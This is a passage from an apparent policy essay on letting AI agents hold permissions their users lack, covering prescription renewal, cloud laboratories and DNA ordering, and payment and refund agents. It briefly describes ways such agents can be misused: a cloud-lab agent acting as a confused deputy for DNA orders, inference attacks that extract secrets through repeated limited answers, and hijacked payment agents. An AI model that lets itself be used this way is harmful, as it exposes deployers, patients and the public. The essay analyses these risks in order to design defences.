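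Stopping new orders also does nothing about tablets that patients already have. Someone who received a 90-day supply yesterday could take the wrong drug for three months. The log lets the deployer find everyone whose renewal had the same fault, such as the same drug renewed without the same blood test, so that a clinician can call them. Without the log, the deployer might have to contact as many as 6,000 people to find the six or so at risk.

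### Ending a waiver and revoking a license

The Utah office may end an agreement "at any time and for any reason", and according to its FAQ, a company gains no property right or license by taking part. The lack of a property right or license matters because the US Constitution bars states from taking property without due process, and courts generally treat a professional license as property.

A physician accused of misconduct in Utah is entitled to notice of the charges and a hearing, where she can present evidence and question witnesses. She can also appeal to a court. The state can suspend her at once if she is an immediate danger to the public, but it must then begin ordinary proceedings. The US Supreme Court struck a similar balance in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), holding that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer's license before a hearing but had to give him a prompt one afterward.

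The Cicero Institute's bill would give AI companies much the same protection that physicians have. The state could suspend a license for "model drift", a decline in the system's performance over time, but the company could contest the decision at a hearing and then in court. Whether the agent could keep working during the dispute would depend on each state's administrative law.

Utah's approach is better for a pilot. Losing a waiver harms a company much less than losing a license harms a physician, and patients would bear the risk if an unsafe agent kept working during a long appeal.

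But if the state can withdraw an agent's permission for any reason, it can do so for a bad one, such as pressure from a competitor. The state could guard against this by publishing its reasons within a few days and letting the company ask for reconsideration while the agent stays off. Once an agent has passed its trials and thousands of people rely on it, the case for a full hearing becomes stronger.

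### Patients who depend on the service

Doctronic can also leave the pilot at any time and for any reason, and the agreement sets no notice period. If either side ends the pilot, a patient with three tablets left will suddenly need a clinician.

The least disruptive way to withdraw the permission is to keep the software running and have a physician approve every renewal. At five minutes each, 2,000 renewals a month would take about 167 hours, roughly the workload of one full-time physician. The grantor should check before launch that the deployer has a physician available.

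If the service closes completely, patients need another way to renew their prescriptions. Utah promises patients in active pilots a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour, but that may not help them after the pilot ends. Doctronic charged $39 for a video visit when it applied to the state. A pharmacist's emergency refill could give many patients another month to find a clinician.

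The Cicero Institute's bill would require each company to have a wind-down plan in case it became insolvent, lost its license or left the market. The company would have to send all patient data to a named custodian within 72 hours and set aside money to cover the cost. The data would help the next clinician, but the bill does not specify who that would be. A better plan would also name a clinic that has agreed to take the patients, starting with those whose supplies will run out first.

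### Withdrawing part of the permission

The grantor often needs to withdraw only part of the permission. Since Utah removed flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's formulary, patients who take them have had to ask a clinician for a renewal, while the service continues for everyone else. If a checker holds the formulary, a removal can take effect with the next order.

It is less clear whether Utah could have removed the drugs without Doctronic's consent. One clause of the agreement requires the company to follow any further safeguards the office prescribes, but another requires both parties to sign any modification. A grantor should avoid this doubt by reserving the right to shorten the list without the other party's consent.

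California withdrew part of Waymo's permission on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

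A week later, Waymo's cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A fault on one type of road may barely change a crash rate averaged over millions of miles, so the company's good overall record was no reason to leave the cars on freeways.

Partial withdrawal is easier for a regulator to order because it harms fewer people. But it works only if the fault lies within the part that the regulator withdraws. If an agent overlooks kidney disease, withdrawing its permission to prescribe one drug will not protect patients who take the others. When nobody knows how far a fault extends, the whole service should stop or return to full physician review until someone does.

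### The Cruise suspension

Finding out how far a fault extends is harder when the company controls the evidence. In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

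Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had meant to show the video without explaining it. Internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff had not pointed out the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees knew about before the meeting.

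On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, effective immediately. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The withdrawal was not complete, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

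The suspension came 22 days after the crash, and for the first 11 days the department did not have the full video. The car had recorded everything, but the department could see only what Cruise showed it. A state that licenses a prescribing agent can avoid this by requiring direct access to the original log entries within a day of a serious event, and by making the company's withholding of any entry grounds for withdrawing the agent's permission.

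## Laboratory access

A university may bar a student from using an expensive instrument until she has taken the training course, and a DNA manufacturer may refuse a customer whose identity it cannot confirm. An agent could do the work for either the student or the customer, but only the student's case resembles a prescription renewal.

### How an agent runs an experiment

A *cloud laboratory* is an automated laboratory that customers operate over the internet. According to The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science*, the laboratory's software coordinates instruments, robots and chemical stocks. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such laboratories are rarer than some warnings about them suggest.

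Companies already pair laboratory machines with AI agents and sell experiments as a service. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, warns that this makes export controls harder to apply. A customer abroad can use a machine remotely even if a government would not let anyone export it.

To run a biology experiment for someone, an agent usually needs to send instructions to the instruments, draw on the laboratory's supplies and order synthetic DNA. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a project that gave a model a narrow form of the first two. It connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria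 in place of living cells. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside controls.
2. A program checked each design against fixed rules on layout, controls, available chemicals and volumes.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the instruments, and robotic arms and a track moved the plates between them.
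4. The laboratory returned its measurements to GPT-5, which analyzed them and designed the next round.

In six months, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. GPT-5 accounts for only part of the lower cost, because the researchers also improved the DNA and the cell extract during the work and gave the model the paper that described the previous record.

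Ginkgo kept control of the laboratory throughout. Its staff wrote all the instrument protocols, and GPT-5 could only choose what went into the wells, within set limits. When it suggested new chemicals, people bought the ones they could find for sale and added them to its list. The users were the researchers, some of whom worked for Ginkgo and could presumably have run the experiments without the model, so GPT-5 held no important permission that its users lacked. But a laboratory could offer the same arrangement to a customer it would not allow to use the instruments.

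Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs turned out to have fundamental flaws after the laboratory ran them. In one, the model changed a volume it was supposed to leave alone, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. The researchers added a rule to the checking program after the first mistake.

With two failures in 480, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.3%, which is acceptable when a failure wastes one plate. The low rate was also achieved by the model and the checking program together. The researchers had to generate twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the program's checks.

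A newer system gives its agents more freedom. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where several agents search the literature, choose chemicals, plan the experiment and write the code that runs the instruments. The system gives the model a plain-language description of each instrument and a standard way to call it. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back correctly.

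A user can ask AutoDNA for an experiment in ordinary language. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still do some of the work. They built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies and stepped in the few times equipment failed.

### Two reasons to keep someone out

The student has no access to the instrument because she might break it or ruin other people's samples. An agent that works through a checked form can remove that reason. A laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether it does, because mistakes show up as wasted plates and repair bills, often within days. The deployer can agree to pay for them. Most harms from a prescription are harder to see and to correct.

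Other people have no access because of what they might make or learn, and their lack of skill is part of the protection. Much laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Turner warns that automated laboratories reduce how much of it a user needs, which opens up useful research but also lowers the barriers to dangerous work. If an agent completes 99% of the experiments people request, its reliability is a good reason both to let the student use it and to keep it from someone with bad intentions.

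It is unknown how much today's systems would help such a person. The AutoDNA demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals. Turner notes that the published paper does not establish that novices could do dangerous biology with AutoDNA or measure how much it might help them.

AutoDNA tests the instrument code in a simulation before running it, which can catch errors such as measuring before the sample is in the machine. But an experiment that runs without errors can still be one that nobody should run. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary on the system: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou wants laboratories to screen experiments before they begin.

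Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, replied that the laboratory would need a biosafety and biosecurity plan in which people explicitly authorize work and can monitor and pause it. If the user can approve her own experiment by clicking a button, that authorization adds almost no oversight. It should come from someone at the laboratory who understands the biology and has no stake in the result.

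### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Most researchers who need custom DNA send the sequence to a company that makes it. According to *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) from NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology and national security, the company or a contractor screens the sequence for potential concerns and also screens the researcher who ordered it. The company then either makes and ships the DNA or refuses the order, and it may alert the authorities if it refuses.

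Neither check is enough alone. A vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match does not prove bad intent, and a respected customer may still order something they should not possess. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explained the customer check in a guide to an earlier US framework. The person ordering should raise no red flags, have a legitimate need for the DNA and belong to a legitimate institution, meaning one that exists legally and has some reason to use such material.

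On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

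- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, NIST will set the standards and test the screening services, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against her institution.

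The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorized, except for limited offline use under set conditions. This arrangement resembles the one in which a separate checker holds a renewal agent's pharmacy key. An agent that controls the machine cannot override the restriction unless it can alter the machine's software.

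Private companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money fall outside the policy, although some suppliers may choose to screen everyone. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that they had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to a coworking office and nobody asked them anything.

NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. The idea has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter supporting mandatory screening, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

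Other governments are also taking up screening. The European Commission has put it in a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, and DSIT and RAND Europe are studying how far British suppliers and users follow it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have effects abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

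### When the customer is an agent

Suppliers check customers on the assumption that a person is ordering. An agent has no employer or research need of its own, so a supplier can verify only the account that the agent uses.

| Whose account the agent uses | Whom the supplier verifies | What the supplier may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user | Whether she has seen the sequence the agent chose |
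| The deployer's | A software company | Who asked for the DNA |
| The cloud laboratory's | The laboratory | Who asked for the DNA and who will get the results |

The last two rows are the dangerous ones. Suppose a respected cloud laboratory lets its agent order DNA for any paying customer. A supplier that has trusted the laboratory for years treats the order as the laboratory's own. A customer who could never have passed the supplier's check then gets through it on the laboratory's reputation, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

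In a cloud laboratory, the DNA may never leave the building, so checking whoever receives the package is not enough. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department, describes guidance that recommends verifying each recipient of a sequence of concern, including the end user, and keeping records of every transfer. For a cloud laboratory, "end user" should include the person who requested the experiment and will see its results, even if she never touches the material.

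An agent's order should name the person it is ordering for, her institution and her project, along with the deployer. She is the one who must have a legitimate need and who can lose her funding. If one agent orders for thousands of people through a single account without naming them, a supplier cannot identify one user's strange requests or stop serving her without cutting off everyone else.

Some customers will object, since a company may not want its DNA supplier to learn what it is working on. The cloud laboratory could check the customer itself and give the supplier only a reference number, keeping the customer's name and project on file for the authorities. That protects trade secrets, but it relies on the laboratory to check properly, so an independent auditor should review a sample of its checks.

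### Giving the permission to a vetted person

AI companies face a similar problem when a biologist asks a general-purpose model about dangerous pathogens. In a *trusted-access program*, a company vets a researcher or institution and then relaxes some of the model's biology restrictions for that customer. Other users still get a refusal.

The company gives this permission to the researcher. Her agent can help with more than a stranger's agent only because the company has cleared her for more, so the intersection rule still applies. If she abuses her access, the company can revoke it without affecting anyone else's. If the company approved the agent itself, anyone who could reach the agent could use the information it held.

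Vetting has weaknesses. A cleared researcher might share her account or let a colleague give her agent instructions. A good reason to study one bacterium does not show that a researcher needs help with all the others. Vetting may also favor people at famous universities over equally careful scientists at small companies, who are harder to check.

An AI company's approval should not count as a laboratory's approval either. The company can judge whether a researcher should get certain answers, but it may know nothing about her training or her laboratory's safety equipment. A cloud laboratory could still borrow the company's practice of tying each agent session to a vetted person and ending the session if her clearance lapses. When work is restricted because of what someone might make, this is better than giving the agent an extra permission.

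### Agents that read secrets and give limited answers

In research, the best case for giving an agent a permission its user lacks is when the user needs a result from restricted data but not the data itself. Suppose a scientist wants to know how many of a hospital's patients have a certain gene variant and responded to a certain drug, but she isn't allowed to read their records. The hospital could let an agent read them all and give her only the number, so she would never receive the information the restriction protects.

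Researchers at Google proposed a general version of this in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). People who don't trust each other often rely on a go-between, or on cryptography that computes an answer without revealing the data behind it. Cryptography is impractical for many tasks, so the paper proposes using a capable model as the go-between. The model's inputs and outputs are limited, explicit rules control where information may flow, and the model keeps no memory afterward. Everyone involved has to trust the same model to do the task correctly and trust whoever enforces the limits.

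*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventions. An inventor is reluctant to describe her idea to an investor who might steal it, and the investor is reluctant to pay for something he has not seen. Each side therefore sends an agent into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer designed to stop outsiders from reading or altering what happens inside. The inventor's agent can describe the invention fully because the investor's agent cannot take the description out of the environment. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the two principals receive the agreement only if the agents reach a deal.

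The investor's agent therefore sees information the investor is not yet allowed to see. Stephenson and colleagues accept that agents will sometimes pay too much or disclose the wrong thing. In their model, spending caps and thresholds for accepting a deal preserve most of the benefit despite these errors.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* states that the scheme's guarantees hold only if the protected hardware and the program running on it are secure. Even in the original model, the hardware can fully protect an invention only up to a certain value. Above that value, the inventor does better to disclose only part of her idea.

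Someone can defeat these limits by asking repeated questions, without breaking into the hardware. Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but k of them can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. Suppose a company's secret is the best concentration of a chemical, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and its agent will say only whether a guess is too low. Someone who halves the range with each guess will find the number in at most 10 questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

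Averages can also reveal an individual's result. Suppose the hospital's agent never discusses individual patients but will give the average test result for any group of at least 15. A user asks about 20 patients and gets 5.0, then asks about the same group without one woman and gets 4.8. Both requests are within the rule, but the totals are 20 × 5.0 = 100 and 19 × 4.8 = 91.2, so the user can work out that the woman's result is 8.8.

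An agent with no memory between questions can't carry one user's secrets into another user's session, but it also can't notice either pattern. A separate program therefore has to keep the history, refuse groups that overlap too closely and count the answers given about each secret. The count should cover all users together, because ten people can ask one question each and share the answers.

Less precise answers also help. If the hospital's agent rounded averages to whole numbers, both would be 5, and subtracting one from the other would reveal almost nothing about the missing woman, but honest users would also get rougher answers. A safer option is for the hospital to approve a short list of questions in advance, since most studies need only a few.

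A laboratory should still let such an agent answer questions about a hazardous method only for people it has already cleared to know the method. Someone who has nearly worked out a dangerous procedure may need only to hear whether the next step would work, so a one-word answer could reveal what the restriction exists to withhold. Spending caps don't help, because they limit only financial losses. The owner of a trade secret can estimate what a leak would cost and decide how many answers to risk, but nobody can confidently estimate the harm from leaking a hazardous method.

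## Payments and refunds

A spending cap works well when a mistake can only lose money, so payments are the easiest place to give an agent a permission its user lacks. Most agents that pay for things don't need such a permission. When a traveler lets an agent book a $300 flight on her card, the agent spends money she could have spent herself. Under Zhang and Xu's definition, this is ordinary delegation, however large the payment.

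An agent has reason to hold a permission its user lacks when the money belongs to someone else, such as a shop or an employer, or when the law doesn't let the user manage her own money.

### Paying with the user's own money

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that ties an agent's payment to records the user has signed. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls these records *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the card details.

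If the user is present, she sees the final cart and signs for it. She can also sign conditions in advance, for example to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. She approves it on a screen that no language model controls, using a fingerprint or similar check.
2. Her signature creates "open" mandates, which contain her conditions and name the agent's own key.
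3. When the price falls to $95, the merchant signs a description of the cart, and the agent uses its key to sign "closed" mandates for that cart.
4. The merchant checks the goods against her conditions, and the company with the card details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary fixed code for this, and either can stop the purchase.

The agent may not reuse her conditions for a second purchase unless the first one fails, so she shouldn't end up with two pairs. But the documentation makes the agent responsible for following this rule, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the card details should therefore keep its own record of used mandates.

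AP2 does not verify the agent's identity. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by signing the agent's identity into its web requests, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Mastercard and American Express have their own programs.

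These schemes help show that the user asked for a payment, but they don't let an agent spend money that she could not.

### A support agent that issues refunds

A shop's customer can ask for a refund but can't take it from the shop's account. If the shop lets an AI support agent issue refunds from that account, the agent has a permission the customer lacks.

Auth0, which sells access-control software, gives a hypothetical example in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). An agent's job is to issue small goodwill refunds, but the only billing permission available covers refunds of any size. When someone asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent pays it.

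Auth0's solution enforces a refund limit outside the language model. If the limit is $50, a request for $75 fails and goes to a human, who sees the amount, the customer and the order number before approving it. Auth0 sends the approval request to "the user", which works if the user is an employee. If the user is the customer, the shop must send it to its own staff instead so that customers don't approve their own refunds.

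A limit on each refund is not enough. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to $50 and three refunds per customer a month. If 100 customers exploit this fully, the shop loses 100 × 3 × $50 = $15,000 a month. A total cap of $400 a day holds the loss to $12,000 in 30 days. The difference grows as more people join in:

| Customers exploiting the limits | Largest 30-day loss without the daily cap | Largest 30-day loss with it |
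|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | $150,000 | $12,000 |

A fraudster can get around the per-customer limit by opening more accounts, but this doesn't raise the daily cap. However, eight refunds of $50 use up the cap, and honest customers then have to wait for an employee. If the cap is reached unusually early, the shop should find out why.

The $50 limit should apply to each order, since otherwise a customer can split a $150 claim into three requests. The agent should also return money only to the card used for the purchase, and never return more than the customer spent.

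The shop can then work out whether the agent is worth having. Suppose the agent issues 1,200 refunds a month, averaging $8 each, or $9,600 in total. If an employee would spend five minutes on each and costs $25 an hour, the agent saves 100 hours, or $2,500. Ignoring the cost of the software, the shop comes out ahead unless the agent pays at least $2,500 more in undeserved refunds than the employee would, which is about a quarter of everything the agent pays out.

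### Why money is easier to risk than health

Whoever grants a prescribing permission can't make a calculation like this, because they would have to weigh hours of a physician's time against strokes and kidney damage. A shop can count its losses at the end of each day, cap them, perhaps insure against them, and sometimes recover the money.

The shop also pays for its own agent's mistakes, whereas patients bear the harm when a state lets an agent renew prescriptions and the agent gets one wrong. A grantor that bears the losses has a good reason to set sensible limits, so outsiders have less need to supervise it.

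Some payments are much harder to reverse than others. A bank may not be able to recover a wire transfer once the recipient has moved the money, and a customer can spend a gift card within minutes. A spending cap also wouldn't stop dangerous purchases that cost little, such as a $90 order for dangerous DNA.

### Air Canada's chatbot

An agent can cost its deployer money without making a payment. In November 2022, a man named Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, the chatbot suggested that he buy a regular ticket and request a partial refund within 90 days. Air Canada, whose policy did not allow refunds after travel, refused to pay.

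Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, Thompson (2024) reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him $650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners.

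The airline's loss came from what the chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had no permission to change the refund terms, and a cap on payments would not have prevented the loss. A shop should have its agent quote refund terms from approved text. If the agent may offer refunds, each offer should count against the cap as soon as the agent makes it.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, a company would be unwise to count on the same argument succeeding elsewhere.

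### Purchasing agents at work

Suppose an employee may spend up to $500 of her employer's money, and the employer lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to $2,000 at her request. The employer probably set her limit because she might choose badly or use the money to benefit herself.

The agent can reduce the first risk by checking the price against a supplier's contract and the order against the department's budget. It does less about the second, because she still decides what to ask for and might favor a friend's company or keep the goods. The employer can restrict the agent to approved suppliers and have someone else confirm each delivery. It should also apply the limit to the combined total of her orders, or she could split a $6,000 purchase into three orders of $2,000.

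A manager who can spend $2,000 could instead approve each order the agent prepares. As with prescriptions, this should be the default, and it needs no added permission. Giving the agent permission to pay is more useful where a manager has already made the decision. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. A clerk who can't pay invoices herself could safely start such a payment, provided she can't change the order or the supplier's bank details.

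### Managing money for someone who may not

The law prevents some people from managing their own money. A court can appoint a guardian, sometimes called a conservator, for an adult who can't handle her finances. Minors can own money and buy things, but in the United States they can usually cancel their contracts, so banks and sellers often want an adult involved.

American law already lets some people control money or property for others who don't control it themselves. A trustee holds legal title to property and must use it for the beneficiary. A *representative payee* receives Social Security benefits for someone who can't manage them. The payee must spend the money on that person's needs, such as food and housing, save what is left, and keep records. The Social Security Administration can replace a payee who misuses the money and demand repayment.

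Software can't fill any of these roles under ordinary American law. A trustee has to be able to own property, which a program can't do. The Social Security Administration appoints people and organizations as payees. Courts need a guardian whom they can question, order to produce accounts and hold responsible for losses. But a person or organization in one of these roles can use software to help. A trustee, for example, may generally delegate tasks if she chooses the helper carefully, sets limits and reviews the results.

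Any added permission must therefore come from whoever holds the role, and can't exceed that person's own authority. For example, a payee could pay the rent and utilities herself and let an agent release up to $40 a week when the beneficiary asks. The beneficiary could then get bus fare on a Sunday without waiting for the payee, and a faulty agent could release at most $2,080 in a year. The payee would still need to talk to the beneficiary regularly, because an agent with access only to the beneficiary's account may not detect that she has stopped buying food.

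Unlike the money the shop refunds, this money belongs to the person the agent serves, who may struggle to notice an error or absorb a loss. Before the agent starts, the payee or the deployer should agree to replace any money the agent loses through a mistake.

### Age-restricted purchases

Laws against selling alcohol to teenagers exist to keep them from drinking it. That reason still applies however good an agent is at shopping, so an agent should never have permission to buy alcohol for them. The main danger is that it will do so by accident. If a family shares an agent, a shop may check the age of the parent who owns the account while a 15-year-old gives the instructions. The shop also can't tell who is giving the instructions when the agent ticks a box saying the buyer is 21.

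The shop should require proof of the recipient's age from an independent source, and the courier should check her identification at the door. According to Eco, AP2's mandates use a format that lets the holder disclose only the facts a particular checker needs. A proof of age in that format could confirm that she is over 21 without giving her date of birth.

An AP2 mandate alone would not be enough, because the parent's signature shows that the parent approved the purchase but not who will drink the wine.

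Parents can lift some restrictions but not others. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that companies would have to turn off virtual currencies for minors until a parent approved them, in products aimed at minors or known to be used by them. After that approval, a child's agent could spend virtual coins within limits the parent had set, but it must not use the parent's saved login to give the approval itself. A parent's approval generally does not allow a shop to sell alcohol to a child.

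### Who pays for a mistaken payment

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain deals specifically with purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow (2026). In the United States, older rules apply, and Goodwin explains that they depend on the kind of payment:

| Payment | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The consumer bears the loss |
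| Consumer credit card | The payment probably counts as authorized, but she can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss |
| Wire transfer or business payment order | The bank's customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

A consumer has much more protection against a thief. If she gives her bank adequate notice, federal law typically limits her loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card or electronic transfer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

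The limit for debit cards and transfers comes from Regulation E, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that covers transfers by another person who lacks authority to make them. But the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable.

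The regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organization, so it is unclear how it applies to software. If the company running the agent is the "person", the consumer gave that company access. If there is no other "person", the transfer doesn't meet the definition of an unauthorized one. Either way, the bank does not seem to owe her a refund under this rule.

It is harder to say what happens if a criminal hijacks a consumer's agent. Regulation E protects her when someone obtains her card or codes through fraud, but the criminal might trick the agent into paying without obtaining them.

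The user may still have a claim against the company that runs the agent. The payment statutes don't settle such disputes, so the result depends on what she asked for, how the agent understood it and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all of a traveler's stated conditions, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. A signed mandate would prove what conditions she set, but not whether she should have had to specify that she needed enough time between flights.

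American Express has gone further than the law requires by promising to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. The promise doesn't protect people who pay by other means.

In Britain, payment companies generally bear the loss from unauthorized transactions, but the law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear who is liable when an agent makes an error. HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need updating for agents in *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026), a consultation that closed in October. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act also addresses agents that act on people's behalf. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

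Consumer payment rules give little protection to a shop or an employer whose agent pays out too much. The shop can try to recover the money from a customer who lied, and either business may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Before letting the agent spend anything, both should agree with the supplier in the contract on who pays for which mistakes.

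## Who the agent answers to

A health assistant that can renew prescriptions works for the patient for most of the conversation, but the state lets it authorize medicines only on certain conditions. When she doesn't meet them, the agent has to refuse her on the state's behalf. With an ordinary assistant, the refusal would come from a bank or a pharmacy. The patient may assume that the agent works for her, whereas a customer who asks a shop's support agent for a refund knows that it works for the shop.

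Software can't owe anyone a legal duty, so the deployer must build the agent to do whatever the patient or the state is owed. A grantor therefore needs to know who can influence the agent, and what they could lose if it approves the wrong requests.

### Professionals who refuse their own customers

Pharmacists already answer to the law for the prescriptions they fill. Under the federal rule on controlled drugs, reproduced in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (2026), a prescription is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription." A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces penalties, as does the person who wrote it.

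A pharmacist might therefore refuse to fill a prescription signed by a real doctor, for example because the customer drove past twenty other pharmacies, offered cash, and asked for the same combination of drugs as the five people before him. The rule doesn't apply to blood-pressure tablets, and Utah keeps controlled drugs out of its pilots, so the rule can only serve as a model for a renewal agent.

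A lawyer's duty of candor to the court goes further, because it can force her to reveal what her client told her. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids her to offer evidence she knows is false. If she learns that her client has lied to the court about something important, she should first urge him to correct it. If he won't, she may have to withdraw, and if that doesn't undo the effect of the lie, she must tell the court.

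The lawyer's duty is narrow. It depends on what she knows, not what she suspects, and it generally ends with the case. In an ordinary trial she doesn't have to volunteer other facts that hurt her client, so he can still confide in her about nearly everything.

A broker's duty requires less judgment. Many trading firms are not members of a stock exchange and reach it through a broker's connection, so, like the patient, they depend on a permission they lack. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires the broker to run automatic checks that block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes in price or size. The broker generally has to control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

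In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate checks.

### What makes a professional refuse

Pharmacists, lawyers and brokerages all have a financial reason to say yes, since their income depends on the person they may have to refuse. A license works against this because someone other than that person can take it away. A pharmacist who ignores forged prescriptions can lose her career, a disbarred lawyer can't simply move to another firm, and a brokerage can lose its own registration and capital. Pharmacists and lawyers have also spent years learning to recognize a bad request, and people who know the work judge complaints against them.

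Even a licensed professional may break a rule under pressure from an employer. In 2022, CVS and Walgreens each agreed to pay about $5 billion to settle lawsuits over opioids, without admitting wrongdoing. The chains' pharmacists were licensed and knew the rule, but the plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that the pharmacies had filled prescriptions with obvious warning signs.

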